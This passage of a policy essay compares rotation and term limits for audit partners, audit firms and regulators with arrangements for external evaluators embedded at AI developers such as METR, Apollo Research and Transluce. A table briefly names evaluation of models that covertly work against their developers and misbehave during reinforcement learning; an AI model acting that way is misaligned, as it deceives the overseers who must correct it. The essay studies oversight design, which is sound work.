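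Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. U4's *What works in anti-corruption* covers 55 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Only one concerned staff rotation, and it found rotation effective only under limited conditions. U4's review of customs rotation includes two cases with different results. Moldova moved 168 customs staff in 2002, and its administration reported that the office in the city of Cahul then collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. In Serbia in the 1990s, however, corrupt networks quickly adapted to officers' new border posts. The review also describes a model in which rotation increases corruption. Companies stop building their own ties with officials who will soon move on, so a permanent go-between builds those ties and sells them to many clients.

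A two-year field experiment in India had better controls but did not isolate the effect of rotation. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) compared industrial plants that chose and paid their own environmental auditors with plants that were assigned auditors at random. The second group's auditors were also paid from a central pool and faced random checks on their work. The experiment showed that the usual arrangement, in which plants choose and pay their auditors, can corrupt the information regulators receive. But any improvement in the second group could have come from the pay, the checks or the random assignment.

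### A job after the term

A fixed end date doesn't stop a company from rewarding a chair with a promised job, because the job comes after the chair has left. By then the company already has its lenient decisions and could save money by hiring nobody. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2021) explains that the company might still keep its promise because the next regulator is watching.

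In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a company seeks approval for a product in every period, and a new inspector examines it each time. No inspector serves twice, so rotation is about as fast as it can be. With the values used in their charts, the product is dangerous half the time. Approval earns the company 20, and a dangerous product does 30 of damage to others. The inspector always finds evidence of danger when it exists and can hide it one time in five, at a personal cost of 0.5. Afterwards the company may offer the inspector a job.

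The company can offer more than the market wage to any inspector who reported no danger. It can't tell an inspector who hid evidence from one who found none, so it rewards both. Refusing to pay the premium would save money once, but later inspectors would notice and report everything they found. If the company weights the next period at 0.9 of the present one, it can credibly promise a premium of up to 2.8, more than five times what it costs an inspector to hide the evidence. Capture becomes possible once that weight exceeds about 0.23.

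The same reasoning removes the protection that rotation gave in the first model. In that model, a new chair ended the deal, so the company weighted the future by δ(1−q). Here, the company's reputation passes from one chair to the next, so the chance of replacement, q, no longer matters. With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the future is worth 9 to the company however often the chair changes, which is more than the 3 it would gain by breaking its word.

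Faster rotation could even help the company. De Chiara and Schwarz treat rare dealings between a company and an agency as equivalent to putting little weight on the future. Suppose each chair does the company one favour and the company discounts by a tenth each year. The company could credibly promise a premium of only about 0.8 under ten-year terms, because the next favour is far away, compared with 2.4 under two-year terms. A shorter term gives each chair less time to do favours, but it lets the company show more often that it rewards them.

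In the model, secret bribes don't work because the next inspector can't see whether the company paid, unless departing inspectors can privately tell their successors what they received. But hiring is public, and the company can defend it as a search for talent.

In the model, such an understanding could hold, but honest reporting is equally stable if nobody expects a reward. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a study of American patent examiners who granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, which fits the theory. They also cite research in which banks were more likely to hire the credit-rating analysts who had rated their securities more accurately, so a future job can also reward good work.

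A ban on all later jobs in the industry would stop this form of capture but waste the inspectors' expertise. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023, revised version), De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, under which only inspectors who reported a danger may join the industry. A job can then no longer be a reward for silence. They note that the United States already applies some conditional rules to procurement officials.

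The idea has drawbacks. A company might neglect safety so that it can hire the inspector who catches it, and an inspector who could fabricate evidence would have a reason to do so. The model rules out fabrication by assuming that evidence is verifiable, which is a strong assumption for AI testing, where people can disagree about whether a result shows a dangerous ability. The head of an institute also signs many findings over several years, and De Chiara and Schwarz find that when inspectors report more than once, the ban should depend on the early reports. Otherwise the company can always try to win over the inspector at the start.

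### What a newcomer has to learn

De Chiara and Schwarz also find that an agency may sometimes do better with less capable inspectors, because a company has less to gain from winning over someone who would probably miss the evidence anyway. An AI institute could hardly accept that safeguard, since its purpose is to find dangers. For such a body, the main drawback of rotation is that each new chair needs time to learn the job.

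The second model compares that drawback with the harm from familiarity. In it, a fully competent and independent chair contributes 1 unit a year. A newcomer's competence starts at zero and reaches 1−e^(−t/a) after t years, where a measures how long learning takes. With a = 1, the chair has 63% of full competence after one year and 95% after three. Familiarity with the companies lowers the chair's annual contribution by c for each year in post, or c·t after t years.

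With a = 1 and c = 0.05, the chair's contribution peaks after three years, at 0.80. Replacing the chair at that point would still be a mistake, because the successor starts from zero. What matters is the average over a whole term of T years:

1 − (a/T)(1−e^(−T/a)) − c·T/2

The second part of the formula is the loss while the chair learns the job, which a longer term spreads over more years. The third is the average loss from familiarity, which grows with the length of the term. The chair's average contribution peaks with a term of about 6.3 years, when the current contribution has fallen to the average for the whole term. If the term is much longer than the learning time, the best length is close to √(2a/c), or 6.32 here.

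The exact term length matters less than avoiding very short terms, because the average stays near its peak of about 0.68 for any term between five and eight years. It is 0.65 at ten years, 0.52 at two years and 0.20 at six months.

| Assumption | Best term | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 year, c = 0.05 | 6.3 years | 0.68 |
| Learning takes twice as long | 8.6 years | 0.56 |
| Familiarity does harm twice as fast | 4.3 years | 0.56 |
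| Knowledge dates at a rate of 50% a year | 4.2 years | 0.46 |
| Each change also costs half a year's work | 7.7 years | 0.61 |
| Preparation halves the learning time | 4.5 years | 0.78 |

In the row on dated knowledge, the chair keeps learning while older knowledge becomes obsolete, so competence levels off at two-thirds of its full value. A long-serving chair then has less advantage over a newcomer, so the best term is shorter. AI may fit this case if each generation of models makes older testing methods less useful. But rapid change could also make the job harder to learn, which would favour a longer term. Knowing how to negotiate with a company, or which staff can run a difficult test, probably stays useful longer than knowledge of any particular model.

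In the model, every newcomer starts from zero. In practice, the candidates with the least to learn have often just left a developer. A body that changes its chair frequently will be tempted to choose them. It may then reduce the harm from chairs growing familiar with the industry over long terms, but do so by hiring people who are already familiar with it. Frequent changes also have a cost that the model leaves out: according to U4's customs review, rotation can break up useful working relationships along with corrupt ones.

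If favours are traded once a year, both models suggest terms of about six years, but only because of the numbers chosen. If favours are traded quarterly, the models conflict. Ending the deal would require a new chair about every 13 months, and a term that short yields an average contribution of only 0.36, little more than half that of a six-year term.

Reducing what the company can offer would preserve more of the body's experience than shortening the chair's term. If chairs serve for ten years on average and trade favours with the company annually, the deal in the first model collapses once the value of each round falls by 30%, even if the term stays the same length.

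## Do audits improve when the lead partner must change?

For more than 20 years, several countries have required lead audit partners to leave their clients on a fixed schedule, which provides real data on the trade-off in these models. The evidence is mixed. Large studies in the United States and Australia found that audit quality stayed about the same throughout a partner's term and after a change. In China, auditors corrected more errors in the last year before a change and in the first year after it.

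Publicly traded companies must publish accounts every year and have an independent audit firm check them. One of the firm's partners leads the audit, settles the hard questions with the client's managers and is responsible for the final opinion. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) found in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* that the median lead partner in the United States spent 293 hours a year on a client, and that other people did about 95% of the work.

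Like the head of an AI institute, a lead partner judges a company on behalf of outsiders but depends on that company for most of the evidence, and deals repeatedly with the same managers. The partner also faces a commercial pressure that the head of a government institute does not, because the client pays the audit firm and can replace it.

### The five-year rule

The professional body for American accountants first required rotation in the 1970s, after Congress investigated the industry. Lead partners could serve for up to seven years and then had to stay off the client's audit for two. Congress tightened the limit after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. As Lennox notes in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to the lead partner and to the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work.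 Both must leave the client's audit after at most five years.

The SEC's rule under section 203 then keeps them off the audit for another five years. Years in either role count towards the limit, so the two partners can't avoid it by swapping jobs. Many of the large audit firms told the SEC they supported the aim of rotation but wanted a shorter cooling-off period.

According to Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025), in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*, the European Union lets a lead partner serve seven years and then requires three years away from the audit. Australia introduced a five-year limit in 2004 with a two-year cooling-off period, which it has since lengthened to five years.

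### American audits under the rule

Until 2017, American companies didn't have to disclose who led their audits, so outsiders could rarely tell when a partner had changed. Gipper and colleagues used confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. The records covered 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014, or 17,903 client-years. These clients were fewer than half of the public companies that American firms audited but made up 85% of the total market value. The lead partner changed 3,852 times, and 62% of those changes came at the five-year limit.

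Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so Gipper and colleagues used several indirect signs. One was the client's accruals, the gap between its profit and its cash flow. Much of this gap depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, and a lax auditor may accept estimates that flatter the company. Other signs were accounts that the company later had to correct, the auditor's warnings that internal controls were weak or that the client might not survive, statistical scores for the risk of fraud, and faults that the PCAOB or the audit firm's own reviewers found in the audit. For most of these measures, they compared each client with itself in different years of a partner's term, which removes lasting differences between clients.

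Almost nothing changed as partners stayed longer, except that clients were more likely to announce corrections to old accounts in the first two years under a new partner. About 6% of clients announced one in an average year, and the chance fell by half a percentage point with each year that the partner served. New partners apparently find some errors that their predecessors missed, as supporters of the fresh look would expect. But the faulty accounts did not come mainly from the ends of partners' terms, so there is no sign here that partners became more lenient over time.

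The study's size is unlikely to explain why it found no effect on accruals. Its tests could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a client's assets for each year of the partner's term, when accruals averaged about 9% of assets.

Inspections measure the auditor's own work more directly, but the evidence from them is much weaker. The PCAOB had inspected only 1,557 of the audits and found faults in 34% of them. The published estimate does not rule out that share rising by as much as two percentage points a year, or about nine points between a partner's first audit and fifth. In the firms' own reviews, major faults became slightly more common as partners stayed longer, rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 8.8%. This increase could easily be due to chance, and Gipper and colleagues advise caution about it, but it is the only result pointing towards capture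 or complacency.

When a partner left early and no retirement, promotion, move or temporary leave could explain it, the partner's last audit was 14 percentage points more likely to have serious faults when the PCAOB inspected it. Firms therefore seem to remove some partners for poor work, or after an embarrassing inspection. If weaker partners tend to leave early, those who reach a fifth year are better than average, which could hide some decline in the audits of partners who stay. Early removal also gives American audit firms a way to deal with a bad partner before the five years are up.

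### What a change costs, and who pays for it

A new lead partner makes an audit slower and slightly less profitable. The table uses the study's estimates to compare the first and last years of a partner's term with the third. It divides clients into a larger and a smaller half by assets.

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the same hours of work | −1.4% | No clear change |
| Total audit hours | +2.2% | No clear change |
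| Lead partner's hours, larger clients | No clear change | −16% |
| Lead partner's hours, smaller clients | +6% | −16% |
| All partners' hours, larger clients | +4% | +4% |
| All partners' hours, smaller clients | +3% | No clear change |

The median audit took 6,530 hours, so the extra 2.2% comes to about 145 hours. Partners promoted more recently needed more additional time in their first year than experienced partners did.

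The drop in fees after a partner change was clear only in cities where audit firms compete hard, which suggests that clients use the change to bargain. A new partner doesn't know the client's managers yet and may find it harder to refuse them. AI institutes don't set fees for developers, but they negotiate with them over access to models, and a new head could start at a similar disadvantage.

At larger clients, the outgoing partner worked much less in the final year while the partners as a group worked more. The likely reason is that the successor shadows the outgoing partner, taking over some of the work before the handover, and so needs no extra hours in the first year in charge. There was no sign of this at smaller clients, where the new partner had to catch up afterwards. This explanation combines data from different periods, since the figures for all partners cover 2008 to 2011 and those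 for lead partners cover 2012 to 2014.

However, interviews support it. For *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations* (2020), Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues interviewed 20 American partners about how their firms handle the change. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, five of the largest firms introduce the successor to the client beforehand as a "relationship partner" who makes no decisions. In another set of interviews, partners thought they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully, which is close to the learning time assumed in the model of a newcomer's competence.

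The study changed somewhat before publication. In a 2018 revision, Gipper and colleagues dropped the fraud scores and the warnings about clients' survival from their main list of measures. They also added an analysis of new review partners and senior managers, who often join at the same time as a new lead partner and whose arrival adds hours to the audit. The final article, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), has "mandatory" in its title, and its abstract gives more prominence to shadowing and new teams and no longer mentions partners who left early. The main conclusion was still that, on average, audits do not get worse over a partner's term and that there is little support for the benefits of a fresh look.

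In the 2017 version, when the lead and review partners were both new, clients were about two percentage points more likely to announce a correction in the first year than after an ordinary change of lead partner. Auditors also reported weak internal controls more often. One newcomer may not be enough to get last year's figures re-examined if the rest of the team accepted them, which matters for anyone who plans to replace only the chair of an oversight body.

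### More corrections in China

In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) measured auditors' work more directly by counting their corrections to companies' profit figures. Since 2006, audit firms in China have had to tell the Ministry of Finance what profit each public company had calculated before its audit. If the audited figure is different, the auditor has found an error and made the company correct it. The partners they studied could spend no more than five years with a client, the same limit as in the United States.

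Audit adjustments were significantly more frequent in the outgoing partner's final year and the incoming partner's first year. The study covered 6,341 company-years between 2006 and 2010, according to CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, which includes an interview with Zhang about the study.

A fresh look should produce the rise in the first year. The rise in the final year is more surprising, and Zhang attributes it to the outgoing partner's fear of what the successor will find. An error in one year's accounts often carries over into the next, where the successor, who had no part in the earlier audit, may find it and tell colleagues. That would damage the outgoing partner's reputation in the firm. The outgoing partner can avoid this by making the client correct the accounts before the handover. The rule therefore changes behaviour before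 the outgoing partner leaves, but only if that partner knows a change is coming and expects the successor to look closely.

Partners may also be stricter in their final year because they have little future with the client to protect, as the model of exchanged favours also predicts. We can't tell from counts of adjustments whether partners are stricter for this reason or because they fear what a successor will find. The difference matters for an AI oversight body because an end date is enough to free a leader from the company, while fear of exposure also requires a successor who is independent enough to criticise.

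Audit adjustments are an imperfect measure of audit quality because they also increase when a company sends its auditor worse accounts, which managers might do when a new partner doesn't yet know the business. Still, an adjustment at least shows that the auditor found a problem and insisted on a change.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because researchers measured different things. Adjustments are made before a company publishes its accounts, whereas accruals and later corrections describe the accounts after the audit. An auditor could catch more small errors around a change of partner without changing the published figures much, so the Chinese and American results could both be right.

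Some of the American studies also rely on doubtful assumptions or narrow samples. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Litt and others of 527 companies that had switched audit firms, which found lower-quality accounts in the first two years under a new partner. Litt and others assumed that every partner had served the full five years, but Gipper and colleagues later showed that 38% of changes happen earlier. Many of the supposedly new partners may therefore have already been in post for some time. Laurion and others found more corrections to old accounts after a change, but they identified partners from companies' letters to the SEC, so their sample consisted mostly of large companies.

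Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited found 171 compulsory changes of lead partner in the United States between 2003 and 2019. Whited told CFO Dive that serious errors seemed, if anything, more likely in the first year or years after a change, and said in CPA Practice Advisor that the sample gave no evidence of improvement in the first two years. With so few cases, these findings are a reason to doubt that new partners bring large benefits, but weak evidence that they do harm.

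Differences in enforcement may matter more. An American auditor who approves bad accounts risks a lawsuit, a critical inspection and questions from investors. If those threats already keep partners careful, a successor's scrutiny adds little. Gipper and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ from those in other countries.

They also suggest that five years is too short for quality to decline. This could explain why American audits stayed equally good, but not the contrast with China, where the limit was also five years. Australia allows a rough comparison between long and short terms. Studies there before the 2004 limit found that audits got worse once a partner had served for more than seven years, although one found the decline specifically outside the six largest firms. Biswas and colleagues found no such decline under the limit. In 25,756 client-years from 2004 to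 2023, accruals were no better or worse after a change of partner, whether compulsory or voluntary, or in any later year of the term.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that the limit works, but their data don't quite show that, because results would also look flat if a partner's tenure made no difference. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need partners who stay for ten years under today's inspections and penalties, which the rule forbids. Gipper and colleagues similarly say that their own results do not show that five years is the best limit or that a limit is justified.

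The Australian study weakens two possible objections to the American one. Australian audit reports have named the partner since the 1970s, so the American result probably isn't due to the secrecy of partners' names. The Australian result also held for smaller audit firms, which are less likely to have a spare partner to shadow the incumbent, so shadowing may be less essential than the large firms believe. But Biswas and colleagues could measure only accruals, and a new partner might miss a lot before it showed up in them.

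### Friendly successors and partners who return

Even when a rule sets the date for changing the lead partner, the audit firm can still choose the successor. Pittman, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Network Analysis of Audit Partner Rotation*, traced the careers of Chinese partners to see how firms make that choice. They compared 4,257 pairs of outgoing and incoming partners with 53,046 pairs that firms could have chosen but did not. Firms preferred successors who had worked on teams with the outgoing partner, especially when the client had complicated accounts.

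Such a successor learns the client's business faster but may hesitate to criticise a former teammate. If outgoing partners are careful because they fear exposure, having a friend succeed them should weaken that fear. CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* reports that the researchers found no such harm. Successors with these ties were more likely to issue modified opinions, in which an auditor warns readers about a problem with the accounts or the company. Wu, who works at the school, attributes this to better transfer of knowledge.

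The result is encouraging for bodies that promote from within, as the UK institute did when it chose a director who had helped set it up. But the firms in the study didn't assign successors at random. They may have picked former teammates they already knew were capable, in which case their skill, more than their ties, would explain the good results.

A partner who expects to come back is a greater concern. China let partners return to a client after two years away. Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) found in *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* that partners who returned treated their old clients more favourably, as measured by modified opinions. Partners were also more likely to return when the client had just faced larger audit adjustments under their replacement. The client may have wanted a more lenient partner back, or the audit firm may have wanted an experienced one for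 a difficult audit.

A rotation rule is weaker if the old partner can return after a short break. The replacement knows that the old partner will soon return and see any criticism, and the client can wait out a strict newcomer. When the SEC was drafting its rule, its former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, warned that a shorter break would let partners stay in touch with the client as "relationship partners" until they could lead the audit again. Successors can also use that role to prepare for leading the audit.

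### From an audit partner to a chair

When a lead partner leaves a client, the audit firm keeps its files, its methods and most of the team. The successor is usually a colleague who has audited similar companies to the same standards. The small drop in fees and the extra 145 hours therefore reflect a change of one person in an organisation that can absorb it. The UK institute, with its large technical staff, has some of that capacity. A trust with five members or a committee without its own testers may depend on the departing person for much of its knowledge.

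Fear of what a successor will find may carry over to AI oversight bodies less well than the benefit of a fresh look. An audit partner who rotates off a client normally moves to other clients of the same firm, where colleagues will hear about any mistakes. The chair of an AI oversight body often leaves altogether, perhaps to join a developer that welcomed the chair's leniency. A former chair would care about a successor's findings only if they reached people whose opinion still mattered to the chair, such as the public or a future employer.

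Shadowing also depends on both people knowing the handover date in advance. None of the changes at the US centre since 2025 had such a date, and a body that learns of a departure in the same week as everyone else can't have a successor ready. Very short appointments also discourage people from learning the job. Italy makes companies change audit firms after nine years and makes firms change partners after seven, so a firm that stays the full nine years needs at least two partners, and one will serve for less time than another. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) predicts that the partner with less time will put less effort into learning about the client, because they will have fewer years to use the knowledge. An acting director who expects to leave in a few months has the same reason not to learn how a developer works.

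Audit rotation is also a narrower change than replacing an oversight body's chair, because the partner gives up only one client and the head of the audit firm can stay. The closest equivalent inside an AI institute is to move the person who leads the testing of a particular developer to a different developer every few years. This would interrupt the relationship most likely to become too comfortable, and the institute would keep both its director and the tester's skills.

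## Is it better to replace the whole auditing firm?

A new lead partner works for the same audit firm as the old one, and that firm still wants to keep the client. Some countries therefore also require companies to change audit firms periodically. This ends the commercial relationship as well as the personal one, but the new firm starts without the team, files and methods that make a change of partner easier.

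When Italy required companies to change auditing firms, incoming firms did worse audits for about three years. The main benefit of the rule seems to have come from the outgoing firms, which were strictest in their final term, when the client could no longer reappoint them. The outside evaluators who have begun to work inside AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because some of their engagements last only weeks or months and they hope for another.

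### The rules in Italy and the EU

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. In the period that researchers have studied, a company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, for at most nine years in total. Italy later replaced this system with a single, non-renewable nine-year appointment.

The EU adopted firm rotation in 2014, after the financial crisis had raised doubts about the audits of banks. Under Regulation 537/2014, a listed company, bank or insurer must normally change its audit firm after ten years, and the old firm cannot audit it again for another four. The ban extends to the firm's network within the EU, so a company can't keep its auditor by hiring a sister firm. The outgoing firm must show its successor the reports it wrote for the company's audit committee. The United States considered a similar rule but did not adopt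 one.

A member state can extend the ten-year limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit the accounts together. A firm that can bid to keep the client has as much reason to please it in year ten as in any earlier year.

Term limits for firms and for partners can also conflict. If the first partner serves the full seven years that the EU allows, a successor has only three years before the whole firm must be replaced, and so has less reason to learn about the client. The firm can avoid this by giving each partner five years, but it has to plan the split from the start.

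### What a new firm costs

Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, measured how audit fees and hours and the quality of companies' reported profits changed when Italian companies had to switch auditing firms. The table compares their results with the American estimates for changing the lead partner within the same firm.

| | New lead partner, United States | New audit firm, Italy |
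|---|---|---|
| Hours in the first year | +2.2% | +17% |
| Fee in the first year | −1.4% for the same hours | −16% |
| Fee in the last year before the change | No clear change | +7% |
| Quality after the change | About the same | Lower for three years |

A new firm needed about eight times as many extra hours as a new partner. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from different countries and periods.

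A firm that charges 16% less for 17% more work earns about 28% less per hour than usual. Accountants call this lowballing, which means bidding low to win a client and expecting to make the money back later. The Italian firms did make it back, since their later fees were above normal by more than the original discount. But a firm could recover the discount only if it kept the client, which under three-year appointments meant winning a renewal. The discount therefore gave a new auditor another reason to be lenient when it knew the client least.

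The three weak years matter more when a company changes auditing firms more often. A company that keeps each firm for nine years spends a third of its time with an auditor that is still learning. If it had to change every five years and learning took just as long, that share would rise to 60%.

The results favour rotation on one point. Cameran and colleagues found no drop in departing firms' effort or quality at the end, although critics might expect these firms to lose interest in the client. The firms did charge 7% more in their last year, possibly because they had no future business with the client to lose.

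The Italian study shows that new firms are expensive and do worse work for a while, and it concludes that the evidence does not support mandatory rotation. However, it compared early years with later years under the same rule, so it can't show whether the rule made every firm more careful, for example because each knew that a rival would eventually go through the accounts. A rival has more reason than a colleague to point out a predecessor's mistakes.

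### Stricter when the client can't reappoint them

Another Italian study is more favourable to limits on tenure. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) compared the three terms that an audit firm could serve with one client. It judged quality by how conservative the accounts were, meaning how readily companies recorded likely losses and how cautious they were about gains. Accounts were more conservative in the last term than in the first two. The link between reported profits and share prices was also consistent with investors placing more trust in the audits of that last term.

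The table shows what each of three explanations would predict about the quality of audits.

| Explanation | Years 1–3 | Years 4–6 | Years 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity makes auditors lenient | Best | Worse | Worst |
| Auditors gradually learn about the client | Worst | Much better | Slightly better again |
| Auditors hope for reappointment | Lower | Lower | Best |

The usual argument for rotation relies on the first explanation, which the result contradicts, at least for relationships of up to nine years. Learning probably explains some of the improvement and fits the weak early years in the study of costs, but most of its benefit should arrive well before year seven. The hope of reappointment fits better, because it disappears exactly when the last term begins. Zanella, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, adds that the risk of being sued over a bad audit matters more to a firm once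 it has no chance of renewal.

So the improvement came before rotation, while the same firm was still auditing the same client. The nine-year cap was necessary, since a firm that can always be renewed never has a last term, but the benefit came from the ban on reappointment. A single non-renewable term, which Italy now requires, should have the same effect from the first year. If this explanation is right, Italian auditors should now be stricter in their early years than they were under three-year appointments, allowing for what they still have to learn.

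Conservative accounts aren't necessarily accurate, though, because a company can exaggerate its losses too. Auditing firms also reached a third term only if the client had renewed them twice. If clients had dropped their strictest auditors, the strictness of those who remained would be even more striking, but if they had dropped the incompetent ones, selection would explain some of the improvement.

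It is also unclear whether anyone could sue an AI evaluator over a lenient report. An evaluator in its last term might therefore be free of the developer's influence but lack the risk of a lawsuit that gives an audit firm reason to be strict.

### The evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House announced that all six would hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem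 Post.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments with set dates that Stan lists also don't limit how long an auditor may serve. A company could keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace it after one unwelcome report.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already let some evaluators in. The table gives the main terms that the companies and evaluators have made public.

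| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from models and from AI-driven research | Six staff with employee-like access; no payment |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
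| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no payment |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No payment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees and would publish its results. The aim is for evaluators to understand Anthropic's systems as well as Anthropic does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment.

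The first results came out three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

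Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning against evidence they aren't allowed to see, so only another evaluator with similar access could tell whether METR had judged that evidence well. This makes a review by a new evaluator more valuable than it is in financial auditing.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

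### Who picks, pays and renews them?

In all six arrangements, the evaluator works inside the company only because the developer agreed to let it in. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable, but a developer could use the same power to keep out a difficult evaluator.

Payment is less of a problem in AI auditing than in financial auditing. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and a temporary workspace.

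Accenture is the exception. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An evaluator with such a large stake in the product may hesitate to say that it is unsafe. But Anthropic would not want to lose such a large customer, which gives Accenture some power too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money.

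Evaluators who take no money can still lose access, which they need to do this work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will write its first report while the terms of the second are still open. An Italian audit firm was in that situation every three years, and the Italian results suggest that auditors are most inclined to be lenient at that point. Any evaluator on short pilots is in the same situation several times a year.

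The evaluators have some protection against this pressure. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but it can't publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR told readers how much Anthropic had removed, which shows that such rights can work. Evaluators of this kind also depend on their reputation for candour, and may care more about it than about being invited back. Still, disclosure works best against visible interference, and readers won't learn about a question that an evaluator decided not to ask.

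Goodfire's position shows another way the roles can blur. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Limiting the length of its assessment would not have stopped OpenAI from considering the purchase.

### Could the evaluators rotate?

Published terms include little about rotation. Transluce's account of its agreement mentions no limit on repeat assessments. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", but these periods may restrict movement between the company and its assessors rather than how long an assessor can stay.

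The shortage of qualified evaluators limits how fast they could rotate. Suppose each evaluator may serve a developer for T years and must then stay away for C years. Others have to cover those C years, so the developer needs at least 1 + C/T evaluators, rounded up. Under the EU's rule of ten years of service and four years away, two are enough. With the same four-year break, the developer needs three evaluators if terms last three years and five if they last one year.

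Six organisations appear to meet this requirement easily: the five in the table and SecureBio, which also works with Anthropic. But they don't all do the same job, and for some kinds of test there may be only one or two suitable organisations. Goodfire, for example, studies what happens inside a model, while Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developers, and neither could simply take over the other's work.

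If only two evaluators can do a job, they will keep replacing each other. Each will know that the other will review its work and that it will later review the other's. They might compete to find each other's mistakes, or learn to overlook them. The Chinese audit partners who came back to old clients and treated them more favourably are a reason to worry about the second possibility.

Rotating evaluators between AI developers also risks exposing one developer's secrets to another, a problem that is less serious in auditing. The risk arises because evaluators with employee-like access learn information that would be valuable to competitors. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep such information from other developers, yet METR also assesses OpenAI. Separate teams can reduce the risk, but if the head of the Anthropic team moved to the OpenAI team, they would still know Anthropic's secrets.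 A long break between the two posts would protect those secrets but leave a scarce expert idle or on less sensitive work.

There is also little sign yet that long relationships are the main danger. METR's list of assessments goes back only to March 2023, when it examined early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Under American rules, a lead audit partner who started then would still have more than a year left before having to rotate off. The Transluce pilot is so short that the evaluators may spend much of it learning how OpenAI works. If Italian audit firms needed three years to reach full quality, a rule that forced AI evaluators out after one year would be hard to justify, even if they learn faster than auditors.

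A longer engagement that the developer can't renew or cut short would suit these conditions better. It would give the evaluator time to learn and remove the incentive that the Italian firms had, in their first two terms, to please the client. It would also make the original choice more important, since a weak evaluator would stay in place for years. Someone other than the developer, such as a public body or a common fund, would therefore have to choose the evaluator.

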